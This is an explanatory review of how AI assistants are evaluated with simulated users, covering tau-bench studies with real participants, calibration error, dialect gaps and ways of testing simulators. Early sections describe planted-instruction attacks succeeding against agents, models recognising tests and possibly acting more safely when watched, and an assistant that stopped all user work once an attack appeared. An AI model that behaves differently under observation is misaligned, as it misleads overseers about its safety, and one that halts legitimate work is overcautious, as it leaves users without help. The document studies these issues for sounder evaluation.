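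A detailed plan can partly make up for a model's reluctance. As ordinary customers, GPT-4o had a lower average success rate than Qwen2.5 70B (50% against 54%), but with planning its rate was slightly higher (69% against 66%). Realistic complaints seem easier to produce than realistic crimes. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), people with at least two years' experience in service jobs rated simulated complaining customers 4.12 out of 5 for realism on average.

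### An assistant that does nothing

Nakash and colleagues removed legitimate requests from their test, so an assistant that refused every request would get a perfect score because it would never issue a forbidden refund. A security score therefore means little without a score on ordinary tasks.

Weak assistants benefit from the same flaw without refusing anything. *AutoDojo* (2026) leaves out AgentDojo's office tasks because, in a first trial, assistants completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of cases. In a legal-work test from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), planted instructions succeeded 30.9% of the time against OSS-120B, an open model, and 66.2% of the time against GPT-5.2. *DTap* attributes the lower rate to OSS-120B's limited context, which made it miss the planted text.

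Lia and Dipta avoid the problem by requiring the assistant both to resist the message and to do what the user wanted. They confirmed that an assistant that does nothing fails all 3,678 versions. Other tests mix tasks that the assistant must refuse with tasks that it must carry out. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), tau2-bench contains both kinds. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) puts a harmless company announcement among requests to send fraudulent emails.

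A strong assistant can resist an attack and still fail to do the user's task. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 completed all the ordinary tasks in 20 AgentDojo banking cases. When the cases contained an attack, it never followed the attacker's instructions, but it also completed none of the user's tasks. Stopping may be wise when someone is trying to steal money, but it could let anyone who can send the user a message stop the assistant from working. A defence can also do more harm than good. In the same experiment, no attack succeeded even without a strict list of permitted actions, and adding one lowered success on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate payment to a new recipient.

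### When the model notices the test

A model may recognise a test because the simulated fraudster is too obvious, or because the inbox contains one strange email among a handful of bland ones. If the model then behaves more carefully than usual, the test will overstate its safety.

Models can tell many tests apart from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 read records of its own conversations and decide which came from tests. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of conventional tests as tests, but also 5.4% of real conversations. Many of the clues were in the format, such as exam-style questions.

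Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In tests for deception or cheating, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

It is less clear whether this changes behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a November study of models that control simulated robots, found signs of suspicion of being tested in the visible reasoning of 6% of hazardous tasks in which the model acted step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obviously dangerous request is easier to refuse and more likely to look staged. In one case, a model suspected a test, guessed that the testers wanted it to follow the instruction, and did so.

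Other evidence is also mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models and reports that a model's ability to detect a test can be a poor guide to whether it behaves differently because of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that added or removed models' thoughts about being tested. This changed how often models acted covertly in one experiment, but had at most small effects in another, on open models. The review also cites evidence that models can behave more safely because of what they learned about tests in training, even when their reasoning never mentions a test. The absence of such remarks, as in Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries in *SayDo*, is therefore weak reassurance.

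Familiar attacks may have a similar effect. When Lia and Dipta tried AgentDojo's attack on ten of its tasks, none of the three models followed it in any of 40 attempts. A plain request from a friend, put in the same place, worked 24 to 34 times out of 40, depending on the model. AgentDojo's attack has been public since 2024, so models may have learned to recognise its wording. Another possible explanation is that the attack claims to come from the user, which may be less convincing than a message from a friend.

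Models are less likely to recognise a test built from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of recognising a test at most 2.6 times as often as in real use. In coding work, replies depend on files and other programs, so the researchers had a language model imitate their responses, with access to the original files and records. Another model could barely tell the imitated responses from the real ones.

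An inbox would be harder to copy because it belongs to someone and contains other people's messages. The method also replays only what users have already done, so it would rarely include a skilled fraudster. The researchers point out that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

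## Comparing simulated users with real people

The most direct way to test a simulated user is to replace it with real people and see whether the assistant's score changes. Two research teams did this in 2026 with tau-bench. Participants played customers of the simulated shop or airline, following much the same instructions as the simulated customer. They chatted with a language model that had tau-bench's usual functions and rules, and the usual automatic check scored the result.

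*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 31 simulators on all 165 tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used only 18 tasks but included people in four countries, to test whether simulators imitate some groups better than others.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
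| Participants | 451 in the United States | About 340 in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria |
| Tasks | 115 retail and 50 airline | 18 retail |
| Conversations | 495 | About 1,400 |
| Model acting as the assistant | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Success with simulated users | Up to 77.8% | 50%, because of how the team chose the tasks |

The assistant scored higher with most of the general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues tried as customers than it did with people. The largest such gap among the 31 simulators was 14 points (77.8%, compared with 63.6% with people), so the typical gap is smaller. The figure for people is also uncertain by at least 4 points either way. With four models specially trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour, the assistant scored lower than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this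 to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

Some newer simulators overestimate the assistant's success rate, and others underestimate it. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the conversations with people, in which the assistant had succeeded 61% of the time. When models played the customer with an ordinary prompt, the success rate was 70% with GPT-5.4 Mini and 40% with both Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers therefore can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount.

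### Calibration error

Average success rates with simulated and real users can match by accident if simulated users make some tasks too easy and others too hard. Seshadri and colleagues therefore compared success rates within groups of tasks. They had GPT-4o play both the assistant and the customer five times on each retail task, then sorted the tasks into six groups by success rate, from 0% to 100%. They gave people three tasks from each group.

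The calibration error is the average gap between the two success rates:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |pᵢ − sᵢ|

For group i, pᵢ is the success rate with people, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users and wᵢ is the group's share of the conversations with people. Two groups had the largest gaps among US participants:

- The tasks with 0% simulated success reached 30.8% with people, a gap of 30.8 points.
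- The tasks with 60% simulated success reached 39.0% with people, a gap of 21.0 points.

These two gaps average 25.9 points. The calibration error over all six groups was 15.1 points, so the other four gaps averaged a little under 10, nearly all of it from lower success with people than with simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users understate an assistant's success on the hardest tasks and overstate it on moderately difficult ones.

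### The gap that a perfect simulator would show

Part of this error would appear even if simulated users behaved exactly like people. The team used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to measure their simulated success rate, and five runs are too few for a precise estimate. If the assistant completes a task 30% of the time, it has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing all five runs. The task would then be in the 0% group, but the assistant would still complete it about 30% of the time with real people. Similarly, a task that happens to succeed in all five runs will usually do worse afterwards. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

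A simple model gives a rough estimate of its size. If the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a task that succeeded in k of five runs has an expected true rate of (k + 1)/7.

| Successes in five runs | Simulated success rate | Expected rate with people, if the simulator is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 71% |
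| 5 | 100% | 86% |

The average gap in this table is 8.6 points. Each group in the study also had only three tasks, which could all be easier or harder than expected. Allowing for this raises the calibration error of a perfect simulator to about 11 points. The measured error was 15.1 points for all US participants and 11.7 for those who speak Standard American English, so noise could account for much of it.

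The model's two largest errors are both about 17 points. It predicts 14% for one group, where people reached 30.8%, and 57% for another, where people reached 39.0%. With three tasks in a group, chance alone often produces errors of 8 to 11 points, and these two groups are the most extreme of six, so they are weak evidence of a real difference.

The even spread is only an assumption. If the assistant always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, sorting them by five runs does little harm. But one result suggests the groups were unstable. When the team reran the simulator with an instruction to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different group. With an even spread, about 11 would have moved even without the new instruction.

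The remedy is to sort the tasks with one set of runs and measure the simulated success rate with another. Zhou and colleagues came close to this by grouping tasks by their average success rate over all 31 simulators, so no single simulator had much influence on the groups. They also had three separate groups of people attempt every task. With nothing simulated, the error between one group and another was 8.1 points. For most simulators the error was between 9 and 15 points, so simulation added only a few points to what chance produces.

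### Dialect, age and country

The comparison between groups of people shows clearer differences, and it doesn't depend on how the team sorted the tasks, because everyone drew from the same 18. Seshadri and colleagues compared White US participants who spoke Standard American English with Black US participants who spoke African American Vernacular English.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
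|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| African American Vernacular English, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
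| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the assistant succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the estimated odds of success were still about 1.8 times higher for Standard American English speakers. With African American Vernacular English speakers, the assistant more often took the right action but got a detail wrong, such as the item (39.0% of tasks, compared with 25.2%).

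The gap grew with age, from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest. The figure for the oldest group is less certain because the team could recruit only 22 African American Vernacular English speakers aged 55 or over. Race and dialect always went together in this sample, so the study can't show whether the assistant misread the dialect or the groups differed in some other way. The differences between the four countries were not statistically significant.

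The simulated customer's 50% is almost exactly the average for Standard American English speakers. It is 4 to 17 points too high for every other group in the table, so a benchmark that relies on it overstates how well the assistant serves them. Comparing averages can also hide errors. The Indian participants' average was only 4 points below the simulated one, but their calibration error was 18.9. Errors in opposite directions had cancelled out in the average.

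### How people write to an assistant

People and simulators write very differently even with identical instructions. In one retail task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number and later thanked the assistant for its help. GPT-4o finished in three messages and the participant in eight.

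Zhou and colleagues counted such features in every message, using word lists and simple text patterns.

| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite words such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of plan or an alternative request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also give more details at the start. On 50 of the tasks, people wrote 32% of their words in the first two messages, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini. This can make a test easier, because an assistant that already has the name, email address and order number doesn't have to ask for them.

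Simulators also push back less when something goes wrong. In an airline task, the assistant pulled up a reservation for the wrong trip. The human participant answered "Wrong reservation", and then repeated it. GPT-4o, simulating the user in the same task, apologised, asked for help finding the right trip and told the assistant to add three bags to the wrong one anyway. Zhou and colleagues also counted frustrated and accusing words, but these counts are weaker evidence than the examples because they cover all messages, not only those that followed a mistake.

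Seshadri and colleagues also found that the simulator was more polite than people, with polite words in 39.2% of GPT-4o's messages and 19.9% of people's. GPT-4o asked questions in 18.8% of its messages, and people did so in 9.8% of theirs. But the average message length was similar, at 13.4 words for the simulator and between 11 and 15 for the various groups of people. The main difference in length is therefore that people mix fragments with longer messages, while the simulator always writes a tidy sentence or two.

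Zhou and colleagues argue that these habits put the assistant in an "easy mode". This is plausible, but they didn't isolate the effect of any one habit on success. The 40% scores with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Llama 3.1 8B show that a model's usual way of playing a customer can also make the test harder.

### The User-Sim Index

To summarise how closely a simulator resembles people, Zhou and colleagues combine six parts into a score from 0 to 100, which they call the User-Sim Index. Four parts cover behaviour. For each feature, such as the share of short messages, the team compares the simulator's value M with the people's value H:

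similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Equal values give a similarity of 100. For short messages, GPT-4o's 1.0% against 29.0% for people gives 7, and for polite messages, 49.0% against 15.3% gives 48. Each behavioural part averages the similarities of its features. The fifth part is 100 minus the calibration error. The sixth compares the ratings that people and simulators give the assistant after a conversation, on questions such as how efficient it was and whether they would use it again. The index is the plain average of the six parts.

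The best simulator, the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing the three groups of people with one another gives a score of 92.7, which is a realistic upper limit for a simulator.

| Part | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style (length, politeness, punctuation) | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| How much information comes, and when | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification (uncertainty, questions, doubts) | 74.5 | 88.0 |
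| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Success rates (100 minus calibration error) | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the assistant | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Communication style accounts for about 42% of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7, and success rates for about 4%. Success rates matter most for judging whether a benchmark's scores would be similar with real people, and on these the best simulator is nearly as close to people as people are to each other. Some features of style can hardly affect the outcome, such as the share of messages that contain a long dash, which language models use far more than people do.

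The figure of 97.4 for people's ratings is surprisingly high, because people who had different conversations would rarely agree so closely on questions with three to five possible answers. It may come from comparing average ratings, which are easier to match than individual ones. Leaving out the ratings would narrow the gap in the total only from 16.7 points to 15.4.

A high index doesn't guarantee realistic success rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an index of only 61.9, but its calibration error was 8.6 points, close to the 8.1 between groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1's error was 11.9 points. Kantharuban and Mueller found the same mismatch with a more elaborate simulator. A classifier rated it the most human-like of the versions that ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, but the assistant succeeded with it only 27% of the time, compared with 40% with the ordinary prompt and 61% with people.

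### When people disagree with the automatic check

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked the participant whether the assistant had completed the task. The answers often disagreed with tau-bench's check, which requires the final database to match the one correct version. Participants counted 70.6% of the runs that scored 0 as successes, and 33% of the runs that scored 1 as failures or only partial successes.

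This means participants were satisfied with about 71% of the runs that failed the check and 67% of those that passed, so the score barely predicted their satisfaction. Their ratings for efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the assistant again were also nearly the same whatever the score.

People's verdicts aren't necessarily the better ones. Participants could not inspect the database and didn't know which final state was correct. (The chat window did display some of the assistant's reasoning and function calls, which is more than most customers see.) Two conversations that Kantharuban and Mueller describe from these tasks show how a satisfied user and a failed check can go together:

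- A customer wanted to swap a pair of earbuds for blue ones at the same price or less. The assistant offered one suitable pair without mentioning the others, and the customer accepted. The check failed the run because the customer's instructions led to a different pair.
- A traveller claimed that the airline had cancelled a flight. The assistant refunded $124 without checking, which the airline's rules forbid.

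Both users got what they had asked for. In the first case, a real customer might never find out about the other earbuds, and many wouldn't mind. In the second, the satisfied user benefited from the mistake, so the check is a better measure than the user's satisfaction. Some disagreements may also come from faulty checks, since Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that later audits found errors in tau-bench's tasks and scoring.

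The 33% is also hard to interpret. One survey answer was for cases where the shop's rules prevented the task and the assistant explained this clearly. Of the runs that received this answer, 81% scored 1. The assistant was right to refuse in such cases, so if the 33% includes them, the person's answer and the check's score don't conflict there.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), a third study, also found that people counted more conversations as successful than the automatic check did. In 239 conversations, 36 people tried tasks from tau-bench's successor with two versions of an assistant. By the automatic check, the first version succeeded in 29.5% of conversations and the second in 36.4%, while the participants considered 56.0% and 62.6% complete. The gap was about 26 points for each version, and the second did better by both measures. This is some reason to trust automatic checks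 for comparing assistants, even where the success rates don't match people's experience, although the study compared only two versions.

A language model's ratings can't simply replace people's either. When GPT-5.1 played the user, it judged task completion slightly more strictly than people did. But it rated the assistant as much more human-like, by about 1.1 points on a question with three possible answers, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again.

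### Who caused the failures

The two main studies seem to disagree about why conversations with people fail. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user and 24% to the assistant, compared with 40% and 49% for simulated users. They conclude that simulations draw attention to the assistant's mistakes and hide the misunderstandings that real users bring.

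Kantharuban and Mueller attributed 21% of the failures in Zhou and colleagues' conversations to the user. They had a language model label the failures, and researchers reviewed the labels in three batches of 100 until almost none needed correction. Excluding failures caused by users or the testing software raised the assistant's success rate with people from 61% to 75%.

A likely explanation for this difference is that Zhou and colleagues had already removed many careless users. GPT-5 scored each conversation on whether the participant had followed the instructions and avoided inventing facts, and the team kept only those that passed. In a test on 51 conversations, GPT-5 passed 36, and an author agreed with 34 of these. It also rejected six that the author considered good. The better assistant can't explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 should make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, which would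 leave users with a larger share of the blame.

Some filter like this is necessary because online participants may rush through a task for the money. But real customers also skim messages and give the wrong order number, so the 63.6% is closer to the success rate with careful people than with everyone. A simulator that matches it would still produce users who are too careful.

Role-play itself causes another kind of mistake. In one of the 18 tasks, the customer has $1,131 left on a card and an order worth more than $1,160. The instructions list what to try, in order:

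1. Split the payment between two cards.
2. Find the most expensive item and cancel only that.
3. Switch every item to its cheapest version.
4. Cancel the whole order.

A participant has to keep track of a stranger's plans while chatting. A real customer, with their own money at stake, would remember what mattered, though they would rarely have worked out four fallback plans in advance. The 62% therefore probably includes many mistakes that a real customer wouldn't make, and the assistant might do better with real customers than with participants.

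*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* describes an attempt to reduce this problem by giving participants the facts of the task gradually, as the conversation required them. But before each reply, participants also saw two suggestions, one cooperative and one resistant, which a language model had usually prepared. The suggestions make the task easier to follow, but they also let a model influence how people behave.

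### From a shop's customers to a personal assistant

Much of the friction in these studies comes from the shop setting, where customers have to prove who they are, find an order number and accept the shop's rules. A personal assistant already has its user's calendar, contacts and messages, so it matters less how early the user mentions their email address.

When someone asks their assistant to book dinner with friends, the right restaurant depends on their preferences, not on a rule. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then gave language models a description of each person and had them repeat the tasks. The models usually matched their human counterparts on whether to buy anything, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. A simulated user can therefore behave as people do on average and still approve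 a restaurant that the person it imitates would have refused.

People may also approach tasks differently from simulated users. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users, about holidays, recipes, gifts and learning a skill. People usually worked towards a plan step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once, except when choosing gifts. This resembles how simulated customers give their details too early. The comparison isn't exact, because the people talked to a wider range of models, and the assistants could only give advice, not book anything.

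The findings about customers don't carry over directly to a simulated user with a fixed knowledge set, such as the one in AppWorld-UL. Tau-bench's simulated customers reveal too much too early, while AppWorld-UL's user never volunteers anything, so adjusting both to reveal less, or both to reveal more, would make one of them worse.

People's judgments should be more reliable for a personal assistant than for a shop's assistant, because users can check their own calendar to see whether a lunch was added. They may still not notice a deleted meeting until someone asks why they missed it, so a survey right after the conversation could miss such errors. Neither of the two main studies followed participants over time, and both had participants play someone else.

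Measures designed for customer service may also miss what matters in other work. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a different team (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) replayed real sessions in which people had worked with AI agents on apps, games and other products. They gave the simulated users ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. The measures adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none of them. A simulated user could therefore look realistic by those measures and still approve a calendar with the lunch on the wrong day.

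## Testing a user simulator before relying on it

Developers who compare assistants with a simulated user should first test the simulated user. There are four ways to do this, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Have different models play the user and see how much the scores change.
2. Read a sample of the conversations and count the simulated user's mistakes.
3. Give the simulated user faults on purpose and see whether the quality measures notice them.
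4. Have people do a small set of the tasks and see whether the assistants rank in the same order.

### Swapping the model that plays the user

Seshadri and colleagues had GPT-4o act as the assistant on all 115 retail tasks of tau-bench and changed only the model that played the customer. They ran each combination three times.

| Model playing the customer | Assistant's success rate | Standard deviation between runs |
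|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The highest and lowest scores differ by 8.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A company that replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as its simulated customer would see its assistant's score rise by about nine points, even though the assistant had not changed. Sonnet 4.5 may follow the customer's instructions better. It may also have seen tau-bench's tasks in training, and Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

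The simulated user in AppWorld-UL has much less freedom, because it can reveal only the answers in its knowledge set. Chen and colleagues had three models play this user while GPT-5.5 was the code agent. The agent's success rate was 39.2% with GPT-4.1 as the user, 41.8% with GPT-5.5 and 44.5% with GPT-5. They conclude that the simulator is stable, since the standard deviation across the three user models is only 2.2 points.

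Changing the simulated user moved GPT-5.5's score by 5.3 points, which is more than its 2.9-point lead over GLM 5.1, the best open model in the test (41.8% against 38.9%). The scores are reasonable for judging roughly how good one assistant is, but not stable enough for ranking assistants that score about the same. GLM's score might have moved in the same direction, so the ranking could still be right. To find out, the team would have to swap the simulated user for both assistants.

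Some of the 5.3-point difference may also be due to chance. If the same assistant attempted 516 tasks twice with the same simulated user, the standard error of the difference between the two scores could be as high as 3 points. Developers should repeat some runs without changing the simulator to distinguish the effect of the swap from ordinary variation.

Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, give an example of what a swap does to a ranking. They compared three ways for an assistant to use its past experience on 207 ToolSandbox scenarios:

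- ToolNet shows the assistant only the functions that have usually followed the last one it called.
- H-EPM shows all the functions and suggests two of them.
- Insight gives the assistant short written lessons about similar situations.

The main experiments used GPT-4o as the simulated user, and the team repeated some of them with GPT-4.1. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, for two small models acting as the assistant.

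| Method | Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o as user | Qwen3-8B, GPT-4.1 as user | Gemma 4 E4B, GPT-4o as user | Gemma 4 E4B, GPT-4.1 as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.500 | 0.462 | 0.588 | 0.575 |
| ToolNet | 0.507 | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.573 |
| H-EPM | 0.476 | 0.496 | 0.554 | 0.559 |
| Insight | 0.556 | 0.527 | 0.620 | 0.583 |

Insight came first with every simulated user, so the main conclusion held, but the order of the other assistants changed. With Qwen, H-EPM rose from last place to second. When Gemma or GPT-4o simulated the user, ToolNet did significantly worse than an assistant with no memory, but with GPT-4.1 the difference almost disappeared. A paper that had used only one of these simulators could have reached a different conclusion about ToolNet. Hwang and colleagues also rebuilt the assistants' memories from conversations with each new simulated user, so the simulator was not the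 only thing that changed.

Swapping the model that plays the user can't reveal a fault that all the models share. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried general-purpose models as customers, and with most of them the assistant scored higher than it did with people. Several such models could agree with one another and all be too easy for the assistant.

### Reading the conversations

Some mistakes are easy to see in a transcript because there is something definite to compare them with, such as the knowledge set or the user's goal. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found several when they replayed real sessions, which means that a simulated user took over a real person's project and worked on it with a new assistant:

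- The real user wanted a payment card as an 8K image. The simulated user noticed that the image was only 1920 × 1080, decided not to insist and approved it.
- The real user first wanted a music app and then an app for free calls. When the assistant couldn't deliver the second, the simulated user dropped both and requested a calculator, which the real user had never mentioned.
- The real user wanted a logo and a banner. One assistant produced both images, and another wrote only prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results perfect.

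The third mistake does the most damage to a comparison of assistants, because it hides the difference between them.

After counting the mistakes, developers can recalculate the scores without the affected runs. Suppose two assistants each attempt 100 tasks, and a reviewer marks every run in which the simulated user made a mistake serious enough to affect the result. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
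|---|---|---|
| Passed | 60 of 100 | 63 of 100 |
| Runs with a serious mistake by the simulated user | 12 (2 passed, 10 failed) | 4 (1 passed, 3 failed) |
| Success rate without these runs | 58 of 88 (65.9%) | 62 of 96 (64.6%) |
| Possible range if every affected run could pass or fail | 58% to 70% | 62% to 66% |

The correction moves A from behind B to ahead of it, but the ranges overlap, so the test can't rank these two assistants.

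Leaving out runs in which the simulated user made mistakes can also bias the results. Those mistakes are probably more common in long conversations about hard tasks, so the remaining tasks may be easier than the full set. Repeating the affected runs avoids this. Reviewers also need to read the runs that passed, since a simulated user can help an assistant by approving or revealing too much. Removing only A's ten failures would have raised its score to 66.7%, and removing only failures can never lower a score.

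In this example, the simulated user made three times as many mistakes with A as with B. If A's confusing questions caused some of those mistakes, removing the affected runs would hide a weakness in A. ToolSandbox checked for this by comparing the simulated user's error rate across three assistants.

A small sample can miss rare mistakes. If a reviewer reads 50 conversations and finds no mistakes, the true rate could still be about 6%. In general, finding none in n conversations gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n on the rate.

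Reading conversations is also a poor way to detect faults that are visible only to someone who knows how the real user behaved. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues gave two people pairs of conversations from the same session, one with a planted fault and one without, and asked them to pick the faulty one. The readers were right 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did best when the simulated user switched languages (68%) or approved broken work (66%), and no better than chance when it revealed all its requirements too early. The conversations without a planted fault also contained ordinary simulator mistakes like those above, which made the comparison harder.

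### Planting faults

A team may also rely on automatic measures of how realistic its simulated user is. A good score on such a measure means little if a broken simulator would get the same score. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this by breaking a simulator on purpose:

1. A language model reads a real session and writes a profile of the user, with the goal, requirements, preferences and writing style.
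2. A simulated user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, follows the profile and works with a new assistant. This is the control.
3. The team changes one thing, such as the goal in the profile, and runs the session again with the same opening message and the same assistant.
4. Each measure scores both conversations. It detects the fault if it reliably gives the faulty ones a lower score, meaning that the 95% range for the average drop lies entirely above zero.

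The team planted ten faults and tried measures from four earlier studies. SimulatorArena (2025) rates how closely a simulated user's writing and behaviour resemble the real person's. VISTA (2026) checks whether the user stays consistent with its profile, knowledge and goal. SWE-Together (2026), from software development, mainly checks whether the real user's requests reappear. The fourth set, from the User-Sim Index, detected none of the faults. The table shows which faults the other three detected.

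| What the faulty user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one assistant and excuses its errors | No | No | No |
| Stays dissatisfied whatever the assistant does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approves broken work | Yes | No | No |
| Stops too early | No | No | Yes |
| States every requirement in the first two messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pursues a different goal | No | Yes | No |
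| Forgets the requirements | No | No | Yes |
| Writes in a different style | Yes | No | Yes |
| Switches to another language | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helps to debug the assistant's work | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six faults and VISTA detected five, but all three missed the simulated user that favours one assistant. That fault matters most for a benchmark that ranks assistants, and it could arise without anybody planting it, because language models tend to prefer their own text.

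VISTA gave simulated users who approved broken work better scores than the controls on all three of its measures, probably because a user who accepts everything has few chances to contradict its profile. If such a user approves a lunch on the wrong day and a program then checks the calendar, the assistant fails without having had a chance to correct the date. If the score is the user's satisfaction, the assistant passes. The same fault can therefore make a test too hard or too easy, depending on how it is scored.

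Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also built their own set of measures, which detected all ten faults. It has three levels:

- **Ranking.** Do the simulated users' reactions rank the assistants in the same order as real users' reactions?
- **Population.** Do simulated users as a group behave like real ones, for example in how often they report bugs?
- **Individual.** Does each simulated user keep the goal, requirements and manner of the person it imitates?

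The perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because the team chose both the faults and the measures and organised both by the same three levels. A fault nobody on the team had thought of would be a harder test.

The margin was also thin for the favoured assistant. The ranking level uses Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings by looking at every pair of assistants:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

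Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Favouritism lowered tau by 0.04 on average, which is less than the 0.056 drop from reversing one of the 36 pairs among nine assistants. With SimulatorArena's ratings of the assistants, tau dropped by 0.03, but this missed the threshold because the range just touched zero.

Faults were also much harder to detect when only some conversations had them. The ranking measure distinguished a faulty set from a clean one 99% of the time when every conversation with the favoured assistant had the fault, 84% of the time when half did, and 55% of the time when a tenth did, which is barely better than guessing. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is free of occasional faults.

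Two faults can cancel out in population measures. The control simulator wrote more messages per session than real users did, so stopping it too early brought its average session length closer to theirs and improved its score. Only the individual measures showed the problem.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then used their measures to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions. A simulator's overall score is the geometric mean of its scores on the three levels, each from 0 to 100.

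| Simulator | Ranking | Population | Individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena's method, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| tau2-bench's method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator led on all three levels. SimulatorArena's method was best at ranking the assistants, with a tau of 0.67. If there were no ties, it put 30 of the 36 pairs of assistants in the same order as real users and reversed six. Sonnet 5 seemed more like a real user but had a tau of only 0.44, which, again assuming no ties, means it reversed ten pairs. A developer choosing between two assistants would be better off with SimulatorArena's method, even though it seemed less lifelike.

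The real users' ranking came from about 1,000 other sessions per assistant. The same language model judged users' reactions in both the real and the simulated sessions, so any misreading by that model would affect both rankings. Because the sessions were about building products, a team testing a calendar assistant would also need its own set of simulated-user faults, such as naming the wrong Jill, revealing the whole knowledge set after one question or approving every purchase.

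### Checking the ranking with a small group of people

Using people in every run is too expensive, but they can check the most important results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly with simulated users, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. Developers should report whether the ranking of the assistants and the main conclusions stay the same when people replace the simulated users.

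Seshadri and colleagues provide a useful design that mixes tasks from six difficulty levels. Each participant did two harder and two easier tasks in random order, which was expected to take 35 to 40 minutes. They removed cues about the customer's identity and manner from the instructions so that participants would behave like themselves. Developers who copy this design should use separate simulated runs to choose the tasks and to measure success, so that regression to the mean doesn't distort the results.

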